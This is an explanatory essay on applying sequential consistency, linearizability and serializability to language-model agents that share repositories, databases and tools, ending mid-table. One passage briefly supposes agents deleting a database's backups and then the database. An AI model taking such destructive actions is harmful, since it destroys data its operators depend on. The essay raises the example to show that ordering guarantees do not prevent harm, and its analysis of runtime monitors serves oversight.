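# Sequential consistency for AI agents that share an environment

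## What does sequential consistency require, and how would it apply to agents?

Sequential consistency is a correctness condition for systems in which several participants read and change the same data at the same time. Leslie Lamport defined it for computers with more than one processor in *How to Make a Multiprocessor Computer That Correctly Executes Multiprocess Programs* (1979). A system meets the condition if the results of every run could also have come from executing all the operations one at a time, in some order that keeps each participant's own operations in the order it issued them. The operations may overlap as long as their results are consistent with such an order.

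Software agents built on language models now share data much as those processors did. This raises the questions of whether the same guarantee could hold for them, what trade-offs it would involve, and what someone checking on the agents could conclude from it.

### Agents and the state they share

An agent is a language model that reads and changes things outside itself through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request, such as "read this file" or "apply this configuration", which the surrounding software executes before returning the result to the model. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these calls as the only channel through which an agent observes or alters outside state. The agent's observations accumulate in its context, a private record that only grows. If an agent reads a value and another agent then changes it, the old value stays in the first agent's context,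 and the first agent keeps reasoning from it until it reads the value again or is notified of the change.

The shared environment is whatever more than one agent can read or change, such as a code repository, a database or a cluster of machines. In *Position*, a paper urging builders of multi-agent systems to control concurrent access, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) classify things as local or part of the environment by who can alter them. An agent's context is local because only that agent can directly alter it. Its mailbox is part of the environment because other agents write to it when they send messages. They count a call as a read if it leaves the environment unchanged and as a write if it alters the environment, so broadcasting a message is a write.

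People run several agents on one repository because a single agent is slow and limited in what it can handle. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described 16 of Anthropic's agents working on one codebase. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel, at a cost of just under $20,000. Carlini ran the agents in parallel because one session can do only one thing at a time and because separate agents can specialise. One removed duplicate code, for example, while another wrote documentation. Lyu and colleagues add that a single agent runs into the limits of its context, and mention a commercial system, Kimi Agent Swarm, that coordinates up to a hundred agents on one job.

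Ordinary users can now do this too. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, describes teams of agents that share a task list, claim work from it and message each other. The tool does not give teammates separate working copies of the files, so Anthropic tells users to assign each teammate different files.

### The definition

The definition of sequential consistency grew out of the mutual exclusion problem, which Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965. In *The Computer Science of Concurrency*, Lamport (2015) dates the field to that year. In the problem, several processes each have a stretch of code called the critical section, and no two may execute theirs at once. Algorithms for this assumed that all processors access the same word in memory. Lamport noticed that each processor actually accesses its own copy, in its cache, and asked what the hardware would have to guarantee for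 the algorithms to remain correct.

*Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*, by Attiya and Welch, defines sequential consistency formally. Each shared object has a serial specification, which is the set of operation sequences allowed when calls arrive one at a time. For a simple stored value, each read must return the most recently written value, and for a queue, each removal must return the oldest item still in it. A sequence of operations on many objects is *legal* if, for every object, the operations on that object form a sequence in its specification.

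Now let σ be an execution, and let ops(σ) be the calls and responses that occurred in it. Write "| p" for keeping only the operations of process p. Then σ is sequentially consistent if there is a legal sequence τ such that

- τ is a permutation of ops(σ), so it contains the same operations with the same results, and nothing else;
- for every process p, ops(σ) | p = τ | p.

Sequential consistency does not depend on clock time, so a process may run far behind the others and read arbitrarily old state, according to Jepsen's *Sequential Consistency*. But once it has observed an operation by another process, it can never observe a state from before that operation.

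### Two flags

Lamport illustrated the condition with a small protocol for two processes, each of which owns a flag. The flags, x and y, both start at 0. Process 1 sets x to 1 and then reads y. Process 2 sets y to 1 and then reads x. Each process enters its critical section only if it read 0.

There are four operations, and each process's write must precede its own read, which leaves six possible orders. Sewell and Flur (2026), in *Relaxed Memory*, a draft textbook on how multiprocessor memory behaves, work through all six:

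| Order of operations | 1 reads y as | 2 reads x as | Who enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sets x, 1 reads y, 2 sets y, 2 reads x | 0 | 1 | Process 1 |
| 1 sets x, 2 sets y, 1 reads y, 2 reads x | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 1 sets x, 2 sets y, 2 reads x, 1 reads y | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 sets y, 1 sets x, 1 reads y, 2 reads x | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 2 sets y, 1 sets x, 2 reads x, 1 reads y | 1 | 1 | Neither |
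| 2 sets y, 2 reads x, 1 sets x, 1 reads y | 1 | 0 | Process 2 |

No row has two zeros, so the processes never enter together. (In four rows neither enters, and a usable version needs some rule for trying again.)

The two reads cannot both return 0, and this can be shown without the list. Suppose they did. Then process 1 read y before process 2 set it, and process 2 read x before process 1 set it. By program order, each process also sets its own variable before reading the other. The operations would therefore have to run in the order 1 sets x, 1 reads y, 2 sets y, 2 reads x, 1 sets x, which is impossible because it puts process 1's write to x before itself.

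Real processors do produce the two zeros. Sewell and Flur show a typical x86 result with 14 such outcomes in a million runs, and about 7 million in 1.2 billion runs on the Arm chip of an iPhone 7. *Hardware Memory Models* (research!rsc, 2021) explains that each x86 processor places its write in its own queue and carries on, so both can read before either write reaches the shared memory. Sewell and Flur conclude that no major multiprocessor architecture is sequentially consistent. Programmers who want sequential consistency at a particular point have to add special instructions there.

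### The same protocol with two agents

Two agents reading a list of open jobs may both want to fix the same failing test. Each posts a claim on the job, then looks for a claim by the other, and starts work only if it finds none. Each agent's claim acts as a flag that it sets and the other reads, so the table applies here line by line. If the place where they post is sequentially consistent, at most one agent starts. Sometimes each finds the other's claim and neither starts.

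Suppose instead that each agent posts its claim in its own copy of the repository and checks for claims only there. Each finds only its own claim, so both start work. The local copies have the same effect as the processor's write queue.

Carlini's agents worked in local copies and claimed a task by writing a text file into a folder of current tasks. The harness was safe because every claim had to pass through one shared repository. When two agents tried to claim the same task, git, the version control system, forced the second to pick another. According to UT Austin course slides that rebuild the design, any atomic claim would work, meaning one that succeeds or fails as a single step. Such a claim combines posting a claim with checking for others, so no other agent can act between the two.

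The order of the two steps also matters. If both agents look at the board before posting, both can find it empty and start, and the run is still sequentially consistent. The condition preserves the order each agent chose, even a bad one. A processor follows the order in a program that someone could inspect and prove correct beforehand, but a language model may choose its order partway through the job and choose a different one next time.

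### From processors to agents

The translation between the two settings runs as follows.

| Multiprocessor | Agents |
|---|---|
| Processor | Agent |
| Memory module | Tool or service that holds shared state, such as a git server or a database |
| Fetch | Read call |
| Store | Write call |
| Program order | The order in which one agent issues its calls |
| Cache | The agent's context |

The last row follows *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which treats compressed context and recent tool calls as an agent's cache, and document stores and databases as the larger, slower memory behind it.

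The hardest part of applying the definition to agents is deciding which orders are "legal". That requires a serial specification, which states what a service should return when calls come one at a time. Memory has an obvious one, but for a tool somebody has to write it. Until they do, it makes no sense to ask whether the tool's concurrent results match some legal serial order. Lyu and colleagues separate two kinds of write that a specification would have to treat differently. A blind write, such as overwriting a configuration key, sets a value regardless of what was there, so repeating it does no harm. A read-modify-write builds on the existing state, so sending the same "create an entry" request twice creates two entries.

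The definition of sequential consistency can apply to agents even though they spend a long time reasoning between operations. Yang and colleagues point out that a tool call takes milliseconds while the model's reasoning between calls takes seconds to minutes, which gives other agents time to change things. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, argues that hardware models, including sequential consistency, do not apply directly to agents because they assume operations of bounded length and a known set of things to be read. That is a fair point about the mechanisms that enforce the guarantee, but Attiya and Welch's definition sets no time limit. It requires only that every call eventually gets a response, and it covers whatever operations occur, whether or not they were foreseen. Lyu and colleagues similarly observe that database locking remains correct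 for agents, though very slow, because what agents do to the outside world is still a sequence of reads and writes. Lamport also gave two hardware requirements that are sufficient for sequential consistency, but whether deployed agents meet them is a separate question from whether the definition makes sense for agents.

### Ordering operations and ordering tasks

Herlihy and Wing's *Linearizability* introduced a condition, linearizability, that is easy to confuse with Lamport's. It also requires a single order of operations that explains every result, but adds that if one operation finished before another began, it must come first in that order. Each operation then appears to take effect at one instant between its call and its response.

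Serializability comes from databases, where operations that belong together are grouped into transactions. In *The Serializability of Concurrent Database Updates*, Papadimitriou (1979) calls a run serializable if it is equivalent to executing the transactions one after another in some order.

For agents, the natural counterpart of a transaction is the whole task, and ordering tasks is very different from ordering operations. Suppose a spreadsheet cell that counts reserved seats holds 5, and two agents must each add one reservation. Agent A reads 5, agent B reads 5, A writes 6, and B writes 6. The run is sequentially consistent, and also linearizable, because the four operations happened in a single order that keeps each agent's calls in sequence, and each read returned the latest value written. But it is not serializable, because running the two tasks one after the other, in either order,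 would leave the cell at 7. Yang and colleagues count this pattern, the lost update, among their representative failures of multi-agent systems.

Lyu and colleagues call a run of several agents correct if running the agents' tasks one after another, in some order, would have given every read the same result and left the same final state. Such an order of tasks also puts all their operations in a single order, with each agent's calls in sequence. If each agent has one task, a run that passes this test is therefore also sequentially consistent. Many sequentially consistent runs fail the test, though, as the seat count example shows.

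### Definitions for agents since March 2026

Nobody had settled which of these conditions agents should satisfy when Yu and colleagues published their position paper in March 2026. They wrote that multi-agent memory consistency "has not been formally defined" and that no framework existed for detecting or classifying violations in practice. They separate the question of when, and in what order, an agent's writes become visible to others from the question of what an agent should do when it reads conflicting or outdated records. They expect both to be harder to answer than in hardware because agents store plans and evidence as well as plain values, the dependencies between agents are implicit, and two records can conflict in meaning even when they are stored in different entries.

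Lamport's condition limits which values a read may return, but it does not specify how a model should interpret two documents that disagree. The general definition of sequential consistency already covered any object with a serial specification, so applying it to agents only required deciding which objects and calls to count, and whether to order single calls or something larger.

Similar work appeared within months. *S-Bus* (May 2026) presents a layer that coordinates agents' shared state and keeps the reads it can observe in causal order within each session. The paper calls this partial causal consistency, a weaker guarantee that does not require a single total order. In June, Lyu and colleagues aimed for serializability. *Always-On Agents* (June 2026), a survey, still found that shared agent memory without governance has no defined consistency level or serializability guarantee.

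Khan's paper, also from June, is the most formally detailed. Its model consists of a finite set of agents, a shared memory and a shared registry of tools. An operation in this model is a small task in the terms above, larger than a single tool call. The agent reads a set of values, spends some time generating, and then commits all its writes at once. Khan describes five ways in which operations can interfere and specifies four of them in TLA+, a formal language for concurrent systems, each with a machine-found example involving two agents and at most four operations. From these Khan builds a chain of five consistency levels, each ruling out one more kind of interference than the level below, and proves by machine that the levels are achievable and distinct.

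Khan claims no new concurrency theory and describes the work as a port of database results. Khan's model also assumes that a language model's output is fully determined by its input, which Khan acknowledges is not true of deployed models. There are now precise definitions for agents of a causal condition weaker than Lamport's and a serializable condition stronger than it, but none of these works adopts sequential consistency itself as the target.

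### Who has to agree

A common description of sequential consistency is that all observers agree on one order of events, and with agents it matters who those observers are.

Agents that share an environment may disagree about the order of events. The research!rsc article describes a hardware test that translates easily to agents. Agent 1 posts claim A and agent 2 posts claim B, while agents 3 and 4 each look up both. Agent 3 finds A and then doesn't find B, while agent 4 finds B and then doesn't find A. Agent 3's results make sense only if A was posted first, and agent 4's only if B was, so no single order fits both. Sequential consistency rules out this outcome, although Arm and POWER processors allow the equivalent.

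If a human operator watches through a dashboard that issues reads like any other participant, those reads are ordered along with everyone else's operations. But the operator can also learn when events happened from outside the system, such as from a clock or a phone call. An operator who knows that agent 1 finished before agent 2 began may expect the order to reflect that, but sequential consistency does not guarantee it. Herlihy and Wing reason from the same position, that of an external observer who sees one item enter a queue before another and then sees the later one come out first. Jepsen recommends linearizability when news of an event travels through a side channel.

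Sequential consistency guarantees that at least one order fits an auditor's record of calls and results, but many orders may fit. In the two-flag table, four of the six orders end with both reads returning 1. Given only those results, two auditors could reconstruct different orders and disagree about which agent posted a claim first, yet both orders would be consistent with everything the agents saw. To determine which claim came first, an auditor needs a system that recorded the order at the time.

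## Is sequential consistency a safety property?

In ordinary speech, a safe system does no serious harm, but in the theory of concurrent programs, a safety property is a requirement whose violation always shows at some definite point in a run, after which nothing can repair it. Sequential consistency as Lamport defined it is not a safety property in this technical sense, although a slightly stricter version is. *Safety, Liveness, and Consistency*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Washington, nevertheless lists sequential consistency as a safety property. Whether it qualifies matters to anyone who wants software to watch a group of agents and stop them when something goes wrong, because such software can act only on what has happened so far.

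### The formal definition

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of executions. Write σ[i] for the first i states of an execution σ. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P,

- there is some i such that σ[i]β is outside P for every continuation β.

Mutual exclusion is an example. Once two processes have been in their critical sections together, no later event can change that.

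A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, a property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has a continuation β that puts αβ in P. Termination is a liveness property, since a program that has not finished yet may still finish. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the program returns the right answer" combines "it never returns a wrong answer" with "it eventually returns".

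Researchers who study shared objects mostly use a version by Nancy Lynch, which covers finite histories as well as infinite ones. Attiya, Hans and colleagues (2013), in *Safety of Deferred Update in Transactional Memory*, state it as two closure conditions, and Guerraoui and Ruppert (2014), in *Linearizability Is Not Always a Safety Property*, add that the set must not be empty. A set P of histories is then a safety property if

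- P contains at least one history;
- P is prefix-closed, meaning that if a history is in P, so is every beginning of it;
- P is limit-closed, meaning that if each history in an endless series is in P and extends the one before, the infinite history they build up to is in P as well.

Sequential consistency passes the first test trivially, because a history with no operations has nothing to explain. It fails the other two.

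### The late approval

The following example shows how prefix closure fails. A purchase request starts as "pending", and only the manager can change it. At 10:00 a purchasing agent reads the request and gets "approved". At 10:05 the manager writes "approved" for the first time.

The full history is sequentially consistent. If the manager's write is ordered before the agent's read, the read returns the latest value written, and this order preserves everyone's program order because each participant performed only one operation. But the history up to 10:04 is not sequentially consistent, because it contains only the agent's read, which returned "approved" when nobody had approved the request, and no order of operations could produce that value.

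Linearizability rules out the full history because the read finished before the write began and so must come first. Sequential consistency does not require this real-time order, so a later event can make an earlier one valid.

The example also shows that sequential consistency does not meet Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety. Suppose the manager never approves and carries on with other work forever. That infinite history is not sequentially consistent, but there need not be a point when the violation became final, because the manager could always have approved later.

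Some events do make a violation final. Suppose the agent reads "approved" and places an order at 10:01, and the manager sees the order at 10:03 and only then writes "approved". The approval must come before the agent's read, the read before the order, the order before the manager sees it, and the manager seeing it before the approval, so no sequential order is possible. The history would be consistent if the manager had approved just as late without having seen the order.

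*Toward A Decidable Notion of Sequential Consistency* (Bingham, Condon and Hu, 2003) calls a read that takes its value from a later write "prophetic inheritance". It argues that a sensible definition should exclude such reads, since a memory system could produce them only by predicting the future perfectly or by controlling what a processor writes next. An agent's tools could come closer to this by accident. For example, a service might report "approved" before a manager has decided, because that manager always approves, and its history would look fine whenever the manager then approved.

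### What a monitor can do

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has no information about future steps, and the program might stop at any moment. It therefore has to reject a run that would be unacceptable if it ended now, even if some continuation would have made the run acceptable.

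If the monitor in the purchasing example lets the agent go ahead at 10:00, the manager may refuse the request after the agent has spent the money. If it halts the agent, it may stop a run that would have satisfied Lamport's definition five minutes later. No monitor of Schneider's kind enforces exactly that definition. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the definition, but it will then stop some acceptable runs.

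A monitor that can delay answers can instead hold back the reply to the agent's read until the manager writes. The read and the write then overlap, so the history is sequentially consistent at every moment, but the agent has to wait five minutes.

### Requiring every prefix to be consistent

The usual stricter rule is that every finite prefix of the history must be sequentially consistent. *Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) defines a sequentially consistent register this way. Under this definition, whoever checks a prefix may add a response to a call that is still waiting, or leave the call out. The agent could therefore legitimately read "approved" if the manager had already submitted the approval at 10:00 and was waiting for confirmation, but not if the manager had not yet submitted anything.

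This changes less for a whole system than it seems to. As Attiya and colleagues point out for transactional memory, the set of histories that an implementation can produce is always prefix-closed, because the implementation produces every prefix of a history on the way to producing the whole. So if every history a system can produce must be sequentially consistent, including the unfinished ones, then every prefix of those histories is sequentially consistent too. The two definitions differ when someone judges a single finished log without considering what the system would have produced had it stopped earlier.

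The stricter rule does bring back a little of the timing that Lamport's definition leaves out. An approval at 9:55 followed by a read at 10:00 gives the manager and the agent exactly the same individual records as the late approval does. Each record contains one operation and its result. The original definition accepts both runs and the stricter one accepts only the first, so separate records without times can no longer settle the matter. Castañeda and Rodríguez prove that a group of monitors with no bound on delays, any of which may crash, cannot in general decide sequential consistency in this form. (How hard it is to check a log after the fact is a separate problem.)

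Even under this rule, the explanation of an event can change afterwards. Bingham and colleagues show how with a six-operation trace, which translates to agents as follows.

1. Agent 2 sets a configuration to "old".
2. Agent 2 sets it to "new".
3. Agent 2 posts "ready".
4. Agent 1 reads "ready".
5. Agent 3 also posts "ready".
6. Agent 1 reads the configuration and gets "old".

After step 4, the only explanation is that agent 1 saw agent 2's post. That explanation fails after step 6, because agent 1's second read returned "old". That read must come before agent 2 wrote "new", and therefore before agent 2 posted "ready". Agent 1's first read came even earlier, so agent 1 must have seen agent 3's post, which did not exist at the time. Yet every prefix of this trace is sequentially consistent.

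Bingham and colleagues propose a condition called decisive sequential consistency that excludes such cases. It requires an order in which the source of each read never changes as the run grows. They prove this equivalent to requiring that no read takes its value from a write that has yet to occur. All the sequentially consistent memory protocols they knew of already met the condition. It is more useful than sequential consistency alone to an operator who wants to know why agent 1 went ahead, because an answer given at step 4 would still be right at step 6.

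### Runs that never end

Limit closure concerns faults that cannot be detected from any finite log. Guerraoui and Ruppert show that even linearizability can fail to be limit-closed. Their counterexample is a "countdown object" with a single operation. On the first call, the object picks a positive whole number k at random, with no upper bound, and does not reveal it. It returns T for the first k calls and F for every later call.

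Suppose one process calls it forever and always gets T. After any finite number n of calls, the results are legal, because k might have been n or more. The infinite history is not legal, because whatever k was, the object should have returned F on call k + 1. So every finite prefix is linearizable, but the infinite history is not. Since there is only one process, the example also shows that sequential consistency is not a safety property for this object.

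Agents face a similar situation when a tool returns "still running" and its documentation says only that the job will finish eventually. If the tool is broken and always returns "still running", you can't prove from any log, however long, that it has violated its documentation. If the documentation says that the job finishes within 100 checks, the 101st "still running" in the log is a violation.

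The cap matters because it leaves finitely many possible outcomes. An object has *finite nondeterminism* if each operation, in each state, has only finitely many possible results. Guerraoui and Ruppert prove that linearizability is a safety property for every such object, while Lynch's earlier proof covered only deterministic ones. For each finite history, they list all the orders and object states that could explain it, and connect each explanation to those that extend it when the history grows by one event. Each history has only finitely many explanations. By König's lemma, an infinite network of this kind, with finitely many branches at every point, contains an infinite path, which gives a single order for the whole infinite history.

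This proof does not carry over to sequential consistency. It relies on real time to ensure that shortening an explanation of a longer history gives an explanation of the shorter one. Without real time, a new operation can be placed anywhere among the old ones that its own process's order permits, and even an ordinary stored value breaks limit closure. Suppose the manager writes "approved" and finishes, and an agent keeps checking a cached copy that says "pending" forever. Any finite number of checks has a valid order with the manager's write last, so each new check pushes the write one place later. But in the infinite history the write must have a fixed position, and every check after it should have returned "approved", so no valid order exists.

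In *Making Weak Memory Models Fair*, Lahav, Namakonov and colleagues (2020) treat reading stale values forever as a failure of fairness, the kind of assumption that liveness proofs need. Their condition, "memory fairness", rules this out by requiring that only finitely many events come before any write. A single memory that applies each write immediately meets this condition automatically, but systems with caches or queues must guarantee it separately.

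The every-prefix rule accepts the endless stale reads because it constrains only finite prefixes, not the infinite history as a whole. That makes it limit-closed by construction, and therefore a safety property, but it also means the system never has to show anyone the manager's approval. Glusman and Katz (2001), in *Extending Memory Consistency of Finite Prefixes to Infinite Computations*, found that earlier work on sequential consistency often made the step from finite to infinite runs informally, if at all. They give conditions under which this step is sound, and expect any reasonable shared memory to meet them.

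Real agents stop eventually, so the practical remedy is a deadline. Schneider makes this point about availability, which is a safety property if it means that nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds, but not if it means only that nobody waits forever. Similarly, a monitor can detect when a cached value exceeds an age limit.

### Which invariants carry over

An ordering guarantee contributes to safety in the everyday sense mostly by providing a way of reasoning. *Abstraction for Concurrent Objects* (Filipović, O'Hearn and colleagues, 2009) compares a program that uses an implemented object with the same program using the object's specification. It identifies when the program with the implementation can end only in states that it could also have reached with the specification. If the threads affect each other only through the shared objects, this holds exactly when the implementation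 is sequentially consistent. If they share anything else, even one variable, the implementation must be linearizable. This second case includes agents that also send each other messages outside their tools.

So if a bad result is impossible in every one-at-a-time order of the calls, it is impossible in the concurrent system too. For example, suppose a booking tool has one operation, "reserve a seat if any is left". No sequence of these calls can reserve more seats than exist, so no number of agents can overbook the room, whatever their prompts or mistakes. The argument depends only on the tool, which is useful with language models because nobody can prove much about which call a model will make next.

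The reasoning works only for invariants that hold in *every* order. In the earlier lost-update example, agents read the seat count and write back a new number in separate calls. Sequential consistency permits some orders of those calls that lose a reservation. The two-flag protocol guarantees that only one agent starts, but only if both agents follow it.

Sequential consistency also allows harmful orders of operations. If one agent deletes a database's backups and another then deletes the database, each call can return exactly what its specification requires. An agent working alone with correct tools is sequentially consistent no matter what it destroys. Preventing such harm requires rules about which actions are acceptable. Schneider's example of such a rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. That is a formal safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by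 recording only whether the program has read a file.

Some everyday safety requirements fall outside this scheme because they are not properties of single runs. For instance, whether a secret leaked depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. Probabilities also depend on the whole set of possible runs, and even linearizability guarantees less about them than people tend to expect.

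### Outcomes that stay possible but become more likely

*Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* (Golab, Higham and Woelfel, 2011) shows that replacing an ideal object with a linearizable implementation can change how often a randomized program produces each result. One example has two processes and a register that starts at 1. Process w writes 2, flips a fair coin that gives 0 or 2, and writes the result. Process p reads the register once. The schedule is chosen to make p's average reading as low as possible.

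If every read and write is a single indivisible step, the expected value of p's read can't be lower than 1. When p reads first, it gets 1, and when it reads last, it gets 0 or 2 with equal probability.

The register can also be built from three bits, numbered 0 to 2. To write a value v, a process sets bit v and then clears all the lower bits. To read, a process scans upward until it finds a set bit, then checks back down in case a lower bit has been set in the meantime, and returns the lowest set bit it found. This implementation is linearizable. Suppose p scans upward, finds bit 1 set, and pauses while w does all its work. If the coin gave 0, p finds bit 0 set on its way back down and returns 0. If the coin gave 2, bit 0 is clear and p returns 1, so the average value p returns is 1/2.

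Each result is allowed on its own, since a reading of 0 fits an order with p last and a reading of 1 fits an order with p first. But the coin now determines which order applies, even though the schedule is the same in both cases. If the register is only sequentially consistent, this can happen even when p starts after w has finished. The register may then return 0 if the coin gave 0 and the outdated 1 if it gave 2.

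Golab and colleagues propose a stricter condition, *strong linearizability*. As a run proceeds, the implementation may add operations to the end of the order but may not change the order already set. In the example, p's read could be placed before w's first write only until that write finished. The coin is flipped after that, so it cannot affect the placement. They prove that under this condition even a scheduler that sees each coin flip as soon as it happens gains nothing from the implementation. For a weaker scheduler, which cannot intervene between a process's coin flip and that process's next operation, they prove that no equally general condition exists.

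Strong linearizability is also hard to obtain. *Using Linearizable Objects in Randomized Concurrent Programs* (Welch, 2022) reports that it is impossible for registers with several writers when the machines communicate by messages. However, many ordinary implementations can be modified to come close to the ideal probabilities.

A language model chooses its actions by sampling, so an agent's next call is random, and many claims about agents are frequencies, such as "it deletes the wrong file in one run out of a thousand". If agents interact only through sequentially consistent tools, they can produce only results that are also possible with ideal tools, but a result that is rare with ideal tools may no longer be rare. *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations* (2021) mentions failure to terminate as one outcome that can become much more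 likely. Agents that settle conflicting claims by waiting a random time and trying again depend on that outcome being unlikely.

The size of the effect for real agents is much less clear. These theorems concern the worst possible schedule, and ordinary network delays are not chosen to produce it. The three-bit example also requires w to act, flip a coin and act again during a single read by p. Agents usually take far longer to choose a call than the call takes to run, so few reads from a linearizable tool will last through another agent's decision, though a test suite or repository search that runs for minutes might. Sequentially consistent tools are more exposed, since a cache can return an old value long after the write without any unusual timing.

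The delays also depend on the agents' choices, because a longer answer takes longer to generate. An attacker who could see those choices and slow down the agents' tools would act much like the scheduler in the theorems. So a failure rate measured in a sandbox with one local database may not hold on a replicated service, even if both are perfectly consistent. Developers who rely on that rate should measure it again on the tools the agents will use.

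## What goes wrong when the order ignores the clock or covers one tool at a time?

Sequential consistency is weaker than linearizability because its order of operations need not match their order in real time. As a result, two tools can each be sequentially consistent while the two together are not, and a tool can return an old value to an agent that has already heard about the new one.

### Two claims in two tools

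Suppose that two agents use the two-flag protocol to claim a job, but agent 1 posts its claims in an issue tracker and agent 2 posts its claims in a chat channel, and the two tools come from different vendors. Each agent knows where the other posts. A run might go like this:

1. Agent 1 posts a claim in the tracker.
2. Agent 2 posts a claim in the channel.
3. Agent 1 searches the channel and finds nothing.
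4. Agent 2 searches the tracker and finds nothing.

Neither agent has found a claim, so both start work. This could happen if each tool's search index lags a few seconds behind new posts.

The tracker's record contains agent 1's post and agent 2's empty search, and the channel's record contains agent 2's post and agent 1's empty search. Each record is valid on its own if the search came before the post. But the combined record has no valid order, because two empty searches correspond to both flags reading 0, and none of the six orders in the two-flag table gives that result.

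Perrin, Petrolia and colleagues (2016), in *On Composition and Implementation of Sequential Consistency (Extended Version)*, illustrate the problem with a similar pair of stored values. Hackett, Wrench and colleagues (2026), in *Substep Linearizability*, turn the pattern into a short proof that sequential consistency is not composable. Process 1 performs operation o1 on object A and then o2 on object B. Process 2 performs o3 on B and then o4 on A. Taken alone, A's operations may go in the order o4, o1, and B's in the order o2, o3. Adding program order gives o1, o2, o3, o4, o1, which is a cycle. (The printed proof has B's pair the other way round, as o3, o2. That order would be compatible with the rest, so the argument needs the reversed pair.)

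They also show that a correctness condition is composable exactly when it meets two requirements. First, if the condition allows an order for the whole system, it must also allow the part of that order that involves any single object. Second, any choice of allowed orders, one per object, must merge into an allowed order for the whole system. Sequential consistency fails the second requirement because program order links an agent's call to one tool with its next call to another, and neither tool's own record contains that link.

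The problem extends beyond stale reads. Herlihy and Wing give an example with two queues, p and q. Process A adds x to p and then to q, while process B adds y to q and then to p. A then takes an item from p and gets y, and B takes an item from q and gets x. The result from p is possible if B added to p before A did, and the result from q is possible if A added to q before B did. These orders can't both hold. Since A added to p before q, they would require B to have added to p before q, but B added to q first.

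### Why linearizable tools combine safely

Linearizability is composable, so a system is linearizable whenever each of its objects is. In the example with two claims, suppose that both tools are linearizable and both searches still come back empty. Agent 2's search of the tracker must have started before agent 1's post there finished, since otherwise it would have returned the post. In the same way, agent 1's search of the channel must have started before agent 2's post finished. Each agent also finishes posting before it starts searching. In clock time, then,

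- agent 2's search started before agent 1's post finished;
- agent 1's post finished before agent 1's search started;
- agent 1's search started before agent 2's post finished;
- agent 2's post finished before agent 2's search started.

Agent 2's search would have started before itself. So at least one agent finds the other's claim.

Herlihy and Wing prove the general case by combining a valid order for each object with the real-time order, which puts one operation before another if it finished before the other began. They show that the combined relation has no cycle by assuming a shortest cycle and finding a shorter one, but comparing clock times also proves it. If an object's order puts a before b, then a started before b finished. If the real-time order puts b before c, then b finished before c started, so a started before c. Links from two different objects can't be next to each other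 in a cycle, because the operation between them would belong to both objects. The two kinds of link must therefore alternate in a shortest cycle, and following them round leads to the contradiction that an operation started before itself.

The vendors do not have to cooperate for this to work, because real time is the same for all of them.

However, Hackett and colleagues show that a condition called quiescent consistency is also composable, even though it is loose enough to break even program order when an object is busy. It fixes the order of two operations on an object only if the object was idle at some moment between them. It is composable because checking each object's record separately is enough to verify it.

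### Tools from different vendors

If a company gives its agents a tracker, a repository and a database from three vendors, the combined system may not be sequentially consistent even when each tool is. No vendor could find the problem by testing its own product, however long it tested, because each product's record is correct on its own. If each tool is linearizable, however, the combined system is too.

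When a transaction spans several tools, the system as a whole can also fail to be serializable even if each tool is. Herlihy and Wing point out that if A and B in the queue example are transactions, each queue's record is strictly serializable (the transactions have a valid order that also respects real time), but the combined record isn't even serializable.

They name two ways to provide a guarantee that is not composable. All the objects can share a central scheduler, or each can follow rules that keep its scheduling compatible with the others'. A gateway that handles every tool call could be the central scheduler for agents, but it could not order changes that people make by logging in to the database directly.

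Gotsman and Burckhardt (2017), in *Consistency Models with Global Operation Sequencing and their Composition (Extended Version)*, give a shared rule for services whose clients eventually agree on one sequence of operations but may work from a local copy in the meantime. A client that switches from one object to another must first send all outstanding operations to the old object's server, then fetch all new ones from the new object's server. In the example, agent 1 would publish its claim in the tracker before fetching the latest posts from the channel, and agent 2 would do the reverse, so at least one of them would find the other's claim. The software that runs an agent could add these steps automatically if each tool supports them. Gotsman and Burckhardt mention that the problem arises in Orleans, a framework for cloud programs, because its replication across regions guaranteed consistency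 only for each object separately.

According to Perrin and colleagues, tools that are sequentially consistent separately are also sequentially consistent together, with no extra steps, if the tools have a fixed order and no participant ever returns to an earlier one. Program order always leads from an earlier tool to a later one, so it can't close a cycle. A pipeline in which every agent reads a ticket, edits the repository and then deploys meets this condition, but no longer does if an agent goes back to update the ticket.

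### When the clock makes no difference

Perrin and colleagues also prove that programs in asynchronous systems cannot distinguish sequentially consistent memory from linearizable memory. In these systems, processes share no common clock, and each runs at its own speed, with no limit on how slow it may be. The proof also assumes that processes influence each other only through the memory and that a single valid order covers all of it.

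The operations in any run on sequentially consistent memory can be listed in a valid order. A second run can perform them one at a time in that order, with the first starting at 2 seconds, the second at 4 seconds, the third at 6 seconds and so on, each lasting one second. This second run is linearizable because no two operations overlap and the clock order matches the valid order. If the memory is deterministic, each process issues the same operations and gets the same results in both runs. Only the waiting times differ, and no process can detect that without a common clock.

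An algorithm that builds a sequentially consistent object on linearizable memory therefore also builds one on sequentially consistent memory. Perrin and colleagues conclude that in such systems the link to real time seems "worthless", though it takes extra work to provide. The result also restores some composability. Two objects that would be linearizable on linearizable memory are sequentially consistent together when both run on the same sequentially consistent memory, because that memory supplies a common order. Two claim boards kept in one sequentially consistent database would therefore be safe for the two-flag protocol.

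Agents meet these conditions only in fairly closed settings, such as a sandbox where several agents share one database and have no other way to communicate. The theorem no longer applies once an agent compares a file's timestamp with the current time.

### News that travels outside the tool

A single message that bypasses the shared memory can break the equivalence. Suppose a customer asks a support agent to change the delivery address on an order from Oak Street to Mill Lane.

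| Time | Event | In the database's record? |
|---|---|---|
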